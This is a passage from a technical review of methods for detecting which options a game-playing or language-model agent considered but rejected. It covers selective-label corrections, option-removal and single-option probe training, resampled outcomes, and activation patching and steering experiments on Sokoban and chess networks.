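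Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, avoid guessing the propensity by assuming that each labelled positive comes with a confidence, the probability that an example like it is positive. Dividing the chance of a label by this confidence gives the propensity. The confidences can be systematically too high or too low, as long as they rank the examples correctly. In medicine, doctors' risk scores for cancer could serve as these confidences. Nobody has an equivalent score for whether a chess network considered the moves it played, and producing one would require the kind of evidence that the probe was meant to supply.

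Their method also requires every positive to have a nonzero chance of being labeled. An agent that always takes its best option can break this condition. Suppose the network represents a certain kind of capture every time it appears, but the agent always rejects it. The propensity is then zero, and the weight $1/e$ is undefined. Reweighting can't help, because the training data contain no executed capture of that kind.

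*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI agent's own training. In its proposed design, a fast component scores candidate actions and lets only some through for execution. The agent learns outcomes only for those, so a candidate with a mistakenly low score may never run, and its score would then never be corrected. Adding randomness to the choice among the admitted actions does not help those below the cutoff, so the design has to guarantee every candidate a minimum chance of execution. A researcher who samples a trained agent's moves at random would face the same limitation if an earlier stage of the agent's computation had already removed some candidates.

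### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues studied data in which a decision determines which labels exist. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to how the others would have behaved. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 work in medicine on verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles whether they have a disease.

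D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a small-loans company. When its loan officers and the AI disagreed, the company could use repayment records to check who was right only if the officers had approved the application. If they refused an application that the AI would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no repayment to record.

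Like a court's decision to release or jail someone, an agent's move determines which labels exist, but executed-only labels lose more information than the court records do. The court knows which outcomes are missing, while a probe's training set labels every unexecuted option zero, as if the court had recorded everyone in jail as having failed to appear. The court also sees both good and bad outcomes among the people it releases, whereas execution can only confirm that an option was a candidate, not that it wasn't.

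Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an evaluation method that relies on some judges releasing defendants whom others would hold, which reveals more of the outcomes. This works because whether a defendant returns to court does not depend on which judge signed the release. The method does not transfer well to an agent, because a network that always gives the same answer to the same input is like a single judge who never varies. Adding other agents would not help either, because whether a queen trade was a candidate is a fact about one network's computation. If another network plays the trade, that shows only that the trade was a candidate for the other network.

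Comparing judges' decisions also teaches us little when all the judges agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating consistent human decisions as a sign that the experts are right, and filling in labels on that basis. If an agent always rejects a certain capture, similar reasoning might suggest that the capture is bad, but it wouldn't show whether the network considered the capture before rejecting it.

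### Choices can reveal what someone considered

Choices can contain information about rejected candidates. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) model a person who notices each available option with some hidden probability and then picks the best of those noticed. They prove that enough data on such choices determines both the person's preferences and the probability of noticing each option.

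Suppose someone prefers A to B, and independently notices A 80% of the time and B 90% of the time. They choose A 80% of the time. They choose B only when they notice B and miss A, which happens $0.9 \times 0.2 = 18\%$ of the time. If B is removed, they still choose A 80% of the time, but if A is removed, they choose B 90% of the time instead of 18%. The new rate shows how often they had considered B, even though they seldom chose it.

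Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use similar asymmetries in how demand responds to changes in the options' characteristics. In a laboratory experiment, they recovered people's preferences and consideration rates from final choices alone. They then applied their model to hotel bookings and Medicare drug plans.

These methods depend on seeing how choices vary as the options change. Ordinary executed-only labels record one choice from one set of options in each position, and the probe's loss doesn't compare the choices made with and without a rival option. The economic models also estimate how often people consider an option across many decisions, which is too general for a researcher who wants to know whether Leela considered a particular queen trade in a particular position.

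Online recommendations have the same two-stage structure, because people can respond only to items a website has shown them. Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, therefore treat the observed positives as the result of both exposure and response, and use exposure data, such as a website's log of the items it displayed, to separate the two. A neural network keeps no comparable log of the moves it considered.

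### One answer per item

Better labels will not be enough if the probe's output allows only one answer. The Sokoban probe's five class probabilities for a square sum to one. In the level with two routes, the agent considers pushing the box left or up from the same square. Even if the activations make it certain that both moves are candidates, the probe cannot give both a probability above 50%. If the researcher records only the top class, the record omits the other move. The bilinear chess probe has the same restriction because its probabilities sum to one across the 64 squares.

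Giving the probe a separate yes-or-no output for every direction does not solve this problem if the labels record only executed moves. The format allows 99% for both LEFT and UP, but the agent's next push can move the box off the square in only one direction, so at most one of the labels is positive. The ideal outputs are $P(\text{executed}=\text{LEFT} \mid h)$ and $P(\text{executed}=\text{UP} \mid h)$, which cannot add up to more than one. Besides changing the output format, the researcher needs labels that mark both directions as candidates.

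### What a 50/50 output can mean

A probe trained on executed moves estimates what the agent will do, given what the probe can extract from the activations. If it gives 50% to LEFT and 50% to UP, the network may represent both candidates, as in the example where the agent holds two equally strong routes at the first tick and takes each of them half the time. But the output can also be 50/50 when the network represents only one route and the probe cannot decode which one.

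A network could store its plan in two activations, each either 0 or 1. The plan is to push left when they are equal and up when they differ, so there is always exactly one plan. If the four combinations are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy loss always outputs 50% for each direction. A probe with a hidden layer could read the plan perfectly. The 50/50 output comes from the linear probe's inability to distinguish two kinds of state, each with a single candidate.

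The raw scores of a softmax probe do not resolve the ambiguity, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If LEFT and UP both score 5 and NEVER scores 0, the two directions get just under 50% each. Scores of 0, 0 and −5 give the same probabilities and therefore the same training loss, so a researcher cannot treat two high scores as evidence of two strong candidates.

Training a more flexible probe helps only in part. If it confidently predicts the agent's choice where the linear probe gave 50/50, the activations contained information that the linear probe missed. That information might be a single plan, or it might be two candidates and their values, which the flexible probe compares to find the winner. If the flexible probe also stays at 50/50, the deciding information may be in another part of the network. Predicting the choice more accurately therefore cannot show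 how many candidates the network represented. That requires labels for the candidates themselves, or an intervention on the activations thought to represent them.

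## Labels from what the agent would otherwise have done

A chess engine can list the good moves in a position, but the agent might never play them. To find what the agent would have done instead, a researcher can remove its preferred option and run it again. If the agent chooses with some randomness, running it many times from the same state can also show its alternatives. Another approach is to train the probe only on states where the agent had a single option, so that no rejected option appears among the negative examples.

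### Removing the preferred option

In the Sokoban level with two routes, option removal works like this:

1. Run the agent on the original level and save its activations at every tick before the first push. The agent pushes the box left.
2. Put a wall in the left-hand corridor and change nothing else.
3. Run the agent on the altered level. It now pushes the box up.
4. Attach the label UP to the activations from step 1, and discard those from the second run.

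After doing this on many levels, the researcher trains a probe to predict the second choice from the saved activations. In a run where the agent went left, predicting the upward route now lowers the probe's loss, whereas it would have raised the loss under labels that recorded only executed moves.

The label can depend on how the researcher removes the option. If an agent cannot push left on one step, it can wait and push left on the next, so the ban has to last for the whole episode. In chess, suppose the network Leela gives 70% to a knight move, 20% to a queen move and 10% to a rook move. Masking the knight move and rescaling the rest gives the queen move 67% and the rook move 33%. The new label is the runner-up from the original output, so the network has computed nothing new. Changing the position to make the knight move illegal makes the network evaluate the board again, but it may also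 change the value of the other moves.

Option removal also misses some candidates. Suppose the network examines a queen sacrifice, finds that it loses, and plays a knight move instead. If the researcher removes the knight move, the network might play a safe rook move that it had barely examined, and that move would get the label instead of the sacrifice. The researcher can remove the rook move as well, but each removal makes the position less like the original, and the network may never choose the sacrifice.

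### When the layout gives away the second choice

A level with one short route and one long route is a poor source of labels. Once a wall blocks the short route, any competent agent takes the long one, so the label reflects the level's layout as much as it reflects the agent.

Bush and colleagues built levels of this kind by hand. Each level offered a short and a long route, either for walking to the boxes or for pushing one box to a target. They made 25 levels of each type, then reflected and rotated them to get 200 of each. By default, the agent took the short route. The levels suit their purpose, which was to test whether changing the activations could make the agent take the long route, but a probe could predict the agent's second choice from the walls alone.

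A better level has three routes. Suppose the box needs four pushes to reach a target by the left-hand route, and nine by either the upward or downward route. If the left-hand route is blocked, the other two are equally short, so the rule "take the shortest remaining route" can't predict which one the agent will take. If the agent goes up in half of these levels and down in the other half, a probe that only computes route lengths will be right half the time. Testing the agent on reflected copies of each level would show whether it simply prefers one direction.

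Even then, if the agent always takes its most probable action, the layout determines the second choice, so a large enough model trained on the boards could learn to predict every choice by imitating the agent. A useful test therefore compares how easily the choices can be predicted from the agent's activations and from the board.

A second, separately trained agent would sharpen the comparison. The researcher could select levels where both agents go left at first but take different routes once the wall is in place. If the first agent's activations predict its own new route better than the second agent's activations do, facts about the level probably don't fully explain the result.

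### Did the first run include the second choice?

The main objection to option removal is that the agent may never have considered the upward route until the wall forced it to. Perhaps it found the left-hand route in the first tick and stopped looking. The label UP would then describe a computation that happened only in the second run. An accurate probe would not show that the agent considered UP in the original run, because the original activations also encode the board, and the probe may compute the next-best route from the board itself.

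The first precaution is to probe only activations from before the change. If the researcher adds the wall partway through an episode and lets the agent keep its memory, the activations may reflect the wall after a single tick. Using earlier activations rules out this leak, but the probe can still read the board from them.

The next check is to train a probe on the raw input. Bush and colleagues gave their baseline probes either one square of the board or a 3x3 patch. The larger patch made the baseline much better but hardly helped the probes trained on the agent's memory, because the memory at one square already holds information from elsewhere. The length of an alternative route may depend on walls at the far side of the board, so a fair baseline for the second choice needs the whole board as input and should include both a linear and a flexible model.

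Networks can process options they do not use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found this in small language models that the researchers trained to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph with two correct paths and a decoy, and the three paths shared no nodes. When the model gave a correct path, the researchers compared how much information its activations before the answer carried about the other correct path and about the decoy. To estimate this mutual information, they compressed the activations into a small set of codes and counted how often codes occurred together.

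| Training | Path length | Information about unused path ÷ information about decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predict several tokens | 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predict the next token | 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt contained both the decoy and the correct paths, so storing the prompt would not obviously favour the unused path. The model seems to have computed something about the unused path. But a model that searches backwards from the goal might mark every node that leads there without comparing the two complete paths. The ratio is also only an average over many graphs.

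A third test of the objection uses the agent's behaviour. If the original activations already represented the upward route, the agent should switch to it faster than if it had to find it from scratch. The researcher adds the wall after the agent has formed a plan, leaves the agent's memory intact, and counts the ticks until the agent settles on the new route. The researcher then checks whether the probe's score for that route, taken before the wall appeared, predicts the number of ticks.

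This looks feasible with the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. They give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. In a separate experiment, they made it stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Their probes' F1 scores rose as its plan improved. A similar pause after the wall appears would let a researcher follow the new plan tick by tick.

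Counting moves instead of ticks could be misleading. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their network walks in cycles at the start of a level to gain more computation. The time before its first push therefore depends on both how long it cycles and how much of the route it has already worked out.

Differences in route difficulty could also produce the predicted correlation. A route of three pushes is probably both easier to decode and quicker to find than one of twelve, even if the agent had considered neither. The researcher should control for this by comparing levels whose alternative routes have similar lengths and numbers of turns, or by using the same level several times and adding the wall at a different tick each time.

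### Training where there is only one option

Single-option training doesn't require a second run. The researcher trains the probe on Sokoban levels where the walls leave only one workable route for a box. The labels still record where the agent pushed the box, but no square is labelled NEVER just because the agent preferred another route. The researcher then applies the probe, without further training, to levels with two routes.

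This helps even when the network uses separate codes for considering and choosing, where executed-only labels worked worst. In single-option levels, ignored options are at (0,0) and executed ones at (1,1), with nothing at (1,0). The widest-margin boundary is where the two coordinates add up to 1. If the score is scaled to be −1 and +1 on the training examples, it equals the sum of the coordinates minus 1.

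| Option | (considered, chosen) | Score after training on executed and rejected options | Score after single-option training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (0,0) | −1 | −1 |
| Rejected | (1,0) | −1 | 0 |
| Executed | (1,1) | +1 | +1 |

The rejected option now scores halfway between the other two. Considering and choosing always go together in the training data, so the probe gives them equal weight. A score of 0 is still ambiguous, because an option at (0.5, 0.5) would also score 0.

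Single-option examples are harder to find in chess. Positions with only one legal move are poor examples because a policy that shares its probability among legal moves gives that move 100% whatever the activations are, so training does not push the policy to represent it. A position with one good move avoids this problem, but the network may still consider some of the bad moves, and the training set would again label those as negatives.

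### Forced and free choices in the brain

The clearest precedent for single-option training comes from neuroscience. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) recorded from two monkeys, J and N. Each monkey had two 96-electrode arrays in the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex, which prepare and produce movements.

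On each trial, a monkey saw two targets and four barriers on a screen. Two of the barriers could make the nearby target easy to reach, hard to reach or inaccessible. Only one target was accessible in a forced choice, while in a free choice both were accessible and earned the same reward. The monkey had to wait up to a second for a signal before reaching for a target.

The researchers trained a linear decoder, the same kind of tool as a linear probe, to distinguish plans to reach left from plans to reach right. They trained it only on forced choices and used the same weights throughout the waiting period, so any change in its output had to come from changes in neural activity. Two hundred milliseconds before movement, it was correct on 99% of forced choices for monkey J and 94% for monkey N. On free choices, it was correct on 96% and 88% in the larger datasets, and on 80% in two smaller ones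 from monkey N.

On some free-choice trials, the decoder first indicated one target and then the other. Kaufman and colleagues counted a trial as a change of mind only if the decoder's output was at least ten times as likely to come from a leftward forced choice as from a rightward one at one moment, and the reverse at another. This happened on 13% of free choices but only 2% of forced ones, so decoder errors are unlikely to explain most of the cases. Although its training labels contained no rejected targets, the decoder could detect a plan that the monkey later dropped.

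On other trials, a barrier moved and blocked one of two accessible targets, much like the new wall in Sokoban. When this happened around the time of the signal to move, monkey J's median reaction time was 68 milliseconds shorter if the decoder showed a plan for the target that stayed open. Monkey N's was 24 milliseconds shorter, but that difference was not statistically significant.

*Spiking attractor model of motor cortex* (2024) offers a possible mechanism. In this simulation, groups of neurons for different targets compete, and the response is faster if the group for the remaining target is already active. Both findings support using switching speed as a test, but they concern the current plan of the animal or model and do not show that either held a second plan in reserve.

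The monkey decoder is also limited because it places every plan on a single left-to-right scale. Having two equally strong plans, which would cancel out, or having no plan would both give a value near the middle. Kaufman and colleagues did not typically see these middle values, which suggests that their monkeys usually held one plan at a time.

Rich and Wallis (2016) applied a similar approach to a brain region that helps compute the value of options, in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained a decoder on trials with one option and used it on choices between two. During a single choice, the decoded activity alternated between states associated with the values of the two options, and this pattern helped predict whether the animal decided quickly or vacillated. This is closer to what a researcher would want for a game-playing agent, because the decoder picked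 up the value of an option that the animal went on to reject, whether or not the animal had planned to move towards that option.

### Whether one option and two use the same code

Single-option training assumes that the network represents an option the same way whether or not another is available. Kaufman and colleagues checked this for their monkeys. Of 104 units (single neurons or small groups) with a clear preference for one target, 102 preferred the same target in forced and free choices. Average responses in the two conditions had a mean correlation of 0.76. The decoder's accuracy on free choices was 96% for monkey J and 77% for monkey N, and retraining it on free choices did not improve these figures.

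These checks compare trials by the target the monkey eventually chose. They do not show that the brain represents a rejected target in the same way as a chosen one. Likewise, in levels with two routes, a probe's high accuracy on the route the agent took would be little evidence of how the agent represents the other route.

A game-playing network could easily break the assumption. Suppose it divides a fixed total strength among the routes, so that a single route has strength 1 but each of two equal routes has 0.5. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would then give both routes a probability of 50%, and the researcher might conclude that the probe had found nothing. The network might also represent rival routes in activations that it doesn't use when there is only one route, and training would not have taught the probe to give those any weight.

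A researcher can test part of the assumption by blocking the chosen route during an episode. If the probe's score for the other route rises as the agent turns to it, the same code applies to that route once the agent has chosen it. The researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether they also mattered while the agent still preferred the first route.

### Sampling the agent again

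If an agent chooses its moves partly at random, a researcher can run it repeatedly from the same state without altering anything. Suppose the agent pushes the box left in 60 of 100 runs and up in the other 40. The label for the starting activations is then 60% LEFT and 40% UP, whereas a single run would have recorded only one of the two moves.

Resampling the agent's next action is a slow way to estimate probabilities the network already outputs, such as Leela's policy probabilities for its first move. Resampling is more informative when the label describes a later event, such as which target a box ends up on, because the agent makes many random choices before that event.

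The worked example comes from language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually pick each token at random according to its probability. In the 2025 workshop paper *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues asked whether a model's activations partway through its reasoning could predict the answers it might give. They got their labels from forking paths analysis, a method introduced in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024).

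The method starts with one complete answer from the model. At each token $t$, the researchers keep the text before it, $x_{<t}$, and substitute each of the most likely alternatives $w$. They let the model finish the text several times and record the final answer each time. The label is the average:

$$o_t = \mathbb{E}_{w,s}\left[R\left(x_{<t},\, w,\, x_{>t}^{(s)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_{>t}^{(s)}$ is the $s$-th completion, and $R$ is a list with a 1 for the answer that completion reached and a 0 for every other answer. The average gives more weight to more probable text. Suppose the next word is "profit" with probability 0.7 and "loss" with probability 0.3. If 80% of the "profit" completions and 10% of the "loss" completions end in answer B, then B's share of the distribution is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$.

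Zur and colleagues did this for ten multiple-choice algebra problems with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model. They trained a linear probe to predict $o_t$ from the activations at token $t$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss. If the probe predicts the distribution $q$, the divergence is

$$D(o_t \,\|\, q) = \sum_a o_t(a)\ln\frac{o_t(a)}{q(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right.

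| Prediction based on | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| The most common answer only | 0.85 |
| Activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct | 0.19 |
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |

The last two figures are for layer 8. Gemma read the same text as Llama, so its activations show how much a probe can predict from the text alone. They account for most of the drop in loss, from 0.85 to 0.19. Llama's activations lower it further to 0.11, and only this further drop suggests that they contain information about Llama's own likely answers that is not in the text.

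That difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. The study covered ten problems, and the researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions. Neighbouring positions often have similar outcome distributions, so both probes may have benefited from seeing nearby tokens in training. The two models also differ in size and training, and Llama's activations may simply give a linear probe a better summary of the text. Repeating the test with two differently trained copies of the same model would address that last point.

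The researchers also tried to steer Llama towards a chosen answer. They took 500 generations ending in that answer and 500 ending in others, subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's, and added the difference while the model was writing. In a question about profit and loss, steering towards the correct answer, "3% profit", worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114. At that point, the success rate fell to almost zero and the outcome distribution shifted to "3% loss".

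Across the text, the logarithm of steering success and the logarithm of the answer's original probability had a correlation of 0.57. The paper concludes that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The steering experiments covered only four examples, because forking paths analysis can take millions of tokens for a single text. A probe that predicts the distribution from one pass would therefore be useful.

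### Why an outcome distribution is not a list of candidates

Several options can lead to the same outcome, and labels that record only the outcome don't distinguish them. For example, a box might reach the same final target by two routes, or two different mistakes in an algebra problem might lead to the same wrong answer.

As with executed-only labels, an option the agent always considers and always rejects will never appear. Rare choices can also be missed. An option the agent takes 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

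The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a Sokoban agent moves at random for ten steps and then heads for the nearest target. It might end up at one target 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a probe could predict these probabilities from the agent's starting position, even though the agent had planned neither route when the researcher recorded the activations. A language model may similarly reach an answer only because a randomly sampled word later sent its reasoning in a new direction.

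The percentages also depend on how the researcher samples. Many systems have a temperature setting $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them to sum to one. Two moves with probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T=1$ change to 75% and 25% at $T=2$, and to about 99% and 1% at $T=0.5$. The activations before the choice are identical in all three cases, so the percentages cannot measure how strongly the network represents each option.

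### Applying these methods to game-playing agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use option-removal labels, single-option training or resampled outcomes to probe a game-playing agent, although this is less certain for chess. The path-finding work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues is among the closest, but its labels come from the graphs.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) studies an agent that explicitly generates alternative actions while it plans in box puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the average number of these branches from 1.70 to 1.89 per episode. In one set of three-box levels, the share of episodes with at least three branches rose from 41% to 56%. Each branch contains one imagined action, so the branches form a log of imagined actions, which Leela and the DRC agents lack. A researcher could use the branches as labels and probe the activations from just before the agent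 produces them, but the labels would omit any option the agent considered without generating a branch.

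## Causal patching on the options not chosen

Labels from a second run show what the agent would have done instead, but not whether the first run used any information about that option. Activation patching can test this. Suppose the agent plays A in the first run and B is the alternative from the second. A researcher replaces the first run's activations that seem to represent B with their values from a position where B is worse. If the agent weighed B against A, the patch should make A more likely. If the probability of A does not change, either the agent did not weigh B or the patch missed the relevant activations.

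Jenner and colleagues patched the squares of a single winning line, so their results concern the move Leela chose. Cruz adapted the method to positions with two plausible lines, which lets researchers patch the line Leela did not choose.

### Two lines of similar strength

Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela's policy gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After either move, the policy also had to give at least 70% to one reply by the opponent, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. Each puzzle therefore had two clear lines of three moves, one of which had to be the puzzle's solution.

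Suppose line A starts with a knight move to e5 and continues, after the opponent's reply, with a queen move to h5. Line B starts with a rook move to d7 and continues with a bishop move to c4. Cruz needed the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares, as they do here, to patch one move at a time. Cruz left out solutions that ended in checkmate because Leela seems to process checkmates differently.

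The patches came from altered boards. A change that spoiled only the rook move would have treated the two lines unequally, so Cruz used changes that kept both first moves legal but made both much less likely.

These conditions cut 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles to about 600. Cruz grouped the puzzles by the pattern of squares in the two lines and plotted results for four groups, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

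Patching the square of B's first move (d7 in the example) consistently raised the odds of A's first move. Patching the square of B's third move (c4) often did so too. Both results held when the lines were swapped. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line. Cruz attributes this largely to Leela dividing its probability between two lines.

The c4 result is more informative because the rook move's logit depends only on the final activations at its own two squares, so patching c4 cannot affect it directly. Information about the bishop's follow-up has to move to another square first. The patch therefore suggests that Leela's choice depends partly on what the rook move leads to, which the output probabilities alone cannot show.

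Much of this information seems to travel through one attention head, L12H12, the twelfth in layer 12. In puzzles with a single line, it carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. For puzzles with two lines, Cruz set individual links in the head to zero to see which ones mattered. The head handled each line separately. In the example, it would connect c4 to d7 and h5 to e5, with no significant link from c4 to e5. This supports the view that Leela processes both lines, but it also means L12H12 is probably not where Leela compares them.

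Checkmates were an exception. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle with two different first moves that both force checkmate on the player's next move, so he built some positions by hand. In these, L12H12 also linked the third-move square of one line to the first-move square of the other. In one, Leela chose neither checkmate, yet the head still attended mainly to the squares of both mating lines, although only weakly. When Cruz altered the position to discourage the rook moves Leela had preferred, Leela favoured the checkmates and the links became much stronger. This is only one handmade position, but it is a rare case where the head processed lines that Leela clearly rejected.

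### Probabilities that sum to one

A rise in A's odds does not show that the network compared the two lines internally. Suppose A and B are the only moves and have equal logits, so each has a probability of 50%. If a patch lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, the probability of A becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 73\%$$

The softmax produces this rise by itself. Different parts of the network could score A and B, each without any information about the other option, and the patch would still make A more likely. Cruz's results for L12H12 are consistent with two separate scores that interact only at the output.

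The softmax would still let B's worth affect the choice. The experiment cannot establish whether the network adjusts its score for one move based on the other. Measuring the odds of both moves does not settle this either, because when the two moves' probabilities sum to one, the log odds of B are the negative of the log odds of A.

The same arithmetic limits what near-ties can reveal about clearly rejected moves. The log odds of A are

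$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = l_A - \ln\sum_{m \neq A} e^{l_m}$$

where the sum covers every move except A. If B accounts for a share $s$ of the probability that A leaves over, lowering B's logit by $\delta$ raises the log odds of A by $-\ln\left(1-s(1-e^{-\delta})\right)$. The table gives the result for three cases in which A's own logit never changes.

| P(A) | P(B) | Rise in log odds of A if B's logit falls by 1 | Rise if B disappears |
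|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the last row, Leela's middle layers might have processed B in detail and detected its flaw. Even so, removing every trace of B would raise the log odds of A by only 0.03 unless the network also adjusted A's score. Log odds are therefore a poor way to detect rejected candidates with little probability. Cruz's puzzles avoid this problem by requiring each first move to have a probability of at least 30%, but a move with 30% is a close second choice, so the results do not show that Leela processes the follow-up to a move to which it assigns very little probability.

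### Separating a comparison from a shared total

The simplest alternative is to compare the raw logits. If the patch on c4 lowers the rook move's logit and leaves the knight move's logit unchanged, the softmax explains the whole change in odds. If the knight move's logit rises, information from the patched square has affected the network's score for the knight move.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher needs to compare logits against a fixed reference. An unrelated legal move C can be that reference, because the difference $l_A-l_C$ equals $\ln(P(A)/P(C))$ and does not depend on B's logit. In the example below, the logits of A, B and C start at 2, 2 and 0.

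| Case | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | ln(P(A)/P(C)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 47% | 47% | 6% | 2.0 |
| Only B's logit falls, by 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.0 |
| B's logit falls by 1 and A's rises by 0.5 | 77% | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |

A becomes more likely in both patched cases, but the last column changes only in the second. The patch could affect one unrelated move by chance, so averaging over several would be safer.

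A rise in A's logit is still not conclusive. Suppose a black pawn on c4 blocks B's bishop and also defends a square that A's queen needs. Activations copied from a board without that pawn would change both lines for ordinary chess reasons. The researcher should therefore vary B's strength in several ways. If the network adjusts A's score based on B's strength, A's logit should fall when B improves and rise when B gets worse, whichever piece caused the change.

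Leela's value output offers another test, because it does not have to divide a fixed total among moves. Suppose the network values a position by its best option, with A worth 0.6, B worth 0.5 and every other move 0.2. Damaging the activations for B should leave the estimate at 0.6, damaging those for A should lower it to 0.5, and damaging both should lower it to 0.2. Damaging B would then lower the estimate only if A were also damaged, as one would expect if the network had kept B as a fallback. If A and B contributed independently to the estimate, damaging B would lower it by the same amount whether or not A was intact. Real value estimates would be noisier.

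When a rival move B has little probability, it also helps to raise its logit instead of lowering it. If B has a probability of 1%, lowering its logit hardly changes the move probabilities, but raising it by 5 takes B to about 60%. A researcher could copy B's activations from a board where B wins and see whether the agent switches. The softmax will again lower the probability of A, so the useful measurement is B's logit relative to unrelated moves. A rise in this relative logit is also harder to produce by accident than a fall, since many kinds of damage can make a move less likely. However, the patch may add information that the original run did not contain.

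### Steering the Sokoban agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the Sokoban agent. They used the handmade levels described earlier, 200 for the agent's own walking routes and 200 for box routes. In each level, they tried to make the agent take the longer route instead of its usual shorter one.

Their tools were the weight vectors of the trained linear probes. Adding the vector $w_k$ to the activations $g$ at a square raises the probe's score for class $k$ there:

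$$g' = g + w_k$$

At every step, the researchers added the vector for NEVER to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used vectors from five randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

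| Layer | Agent routes, trained probe | Agent routes, random probe | Box routes, trained probe | Box routes, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better than the random ones at every layer, so the agent's behaviour depends on the representation that the probes read. But the random baselines are surprisingly high. For agent routes, the random probes' results varied about as much as their averages, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent often. Apparently, disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The box results at layer 3 are the hardest to explain this way, because random vectors almost never worked there.

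Bush and colleagues also tried leaving out the NEVER vectors. Success rates fell in both types of level, but much more for agent routes. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and plans box routes in a different way. Much of the effect in the agent-route levels therefore came from suppressing the preferred route. This is similar to adding a wall, except that the researcher makes the change inside the network. As with a wall, the agent may have worked out the longer route only after the intervention.

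### Adding a route and finding one already there

Successful steering shows that the agent's activations can represent the longer route and that later computation acts on it. It does not show that the route was represented before the intervention, because adding $w_k$ changes the probe's score by the same amount whether the activations already contained a weak trace of the route or none.

In a second experiment, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks attractive but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels on its own, but it solved the vast majority when forced to stand still for a few steps first. In similar levels, the probes showed why the delay helped. The agent first planned to push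 the box into the entrance, then gradually extended a planned path back from the far end of the corridor until the path conflicted with that push.

In the experiments, adding probe vectors could replace this extra computation. For example, adding the vector for the agent stepping into the entrance led the agent to move the box out of the way and solve levels that it otherwise failed. The steering worked even though the agent had not yet found the plan on its own.

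The same experiment gives some evidence that the agent's plans interact. At layer 2, adding a vector for the agent's path often succeeded, but adding one for the box's direction did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box vector was much more successful than the path vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, information about where the agent needs to walk changes where it plans to push the box. This is closer to an internal comparison than anything in the chess results, although it concerns two parts of one solution rather than two rival routes.

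To test whether a rejected route was already present, a researcher could vary the size of the push. Suppose the agent takes a route once the probe's score for it reaches a threshold $\theta$. Adding $\alpha w$ raises the score from $w \cdot g$ to $w \cdot g + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, so the smallest push that works is

$$\alpha = \frac{\theta - w \cdot g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

With $\theta = 3$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 4$, a route that starts with a score of 0 needs $\alpha = 0.75$, and one that starts with a score of 2 needs only 0.25. At full strength, $\alpha = 1$, both succeed, so the result doesn't distinguish them. Bush and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found that pushes could be too weak to have an effect or strong enough to disrupt the agent, but they reported averages over levels. Comparing each level's smallest effective push with its original probe score would be more informative,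 provided the routes compared were equally long.

Subtraction is a more direct test. The researcher removes whatever the activations contain along the probe's direction:

$$g' = g - \frac{w \cdot g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

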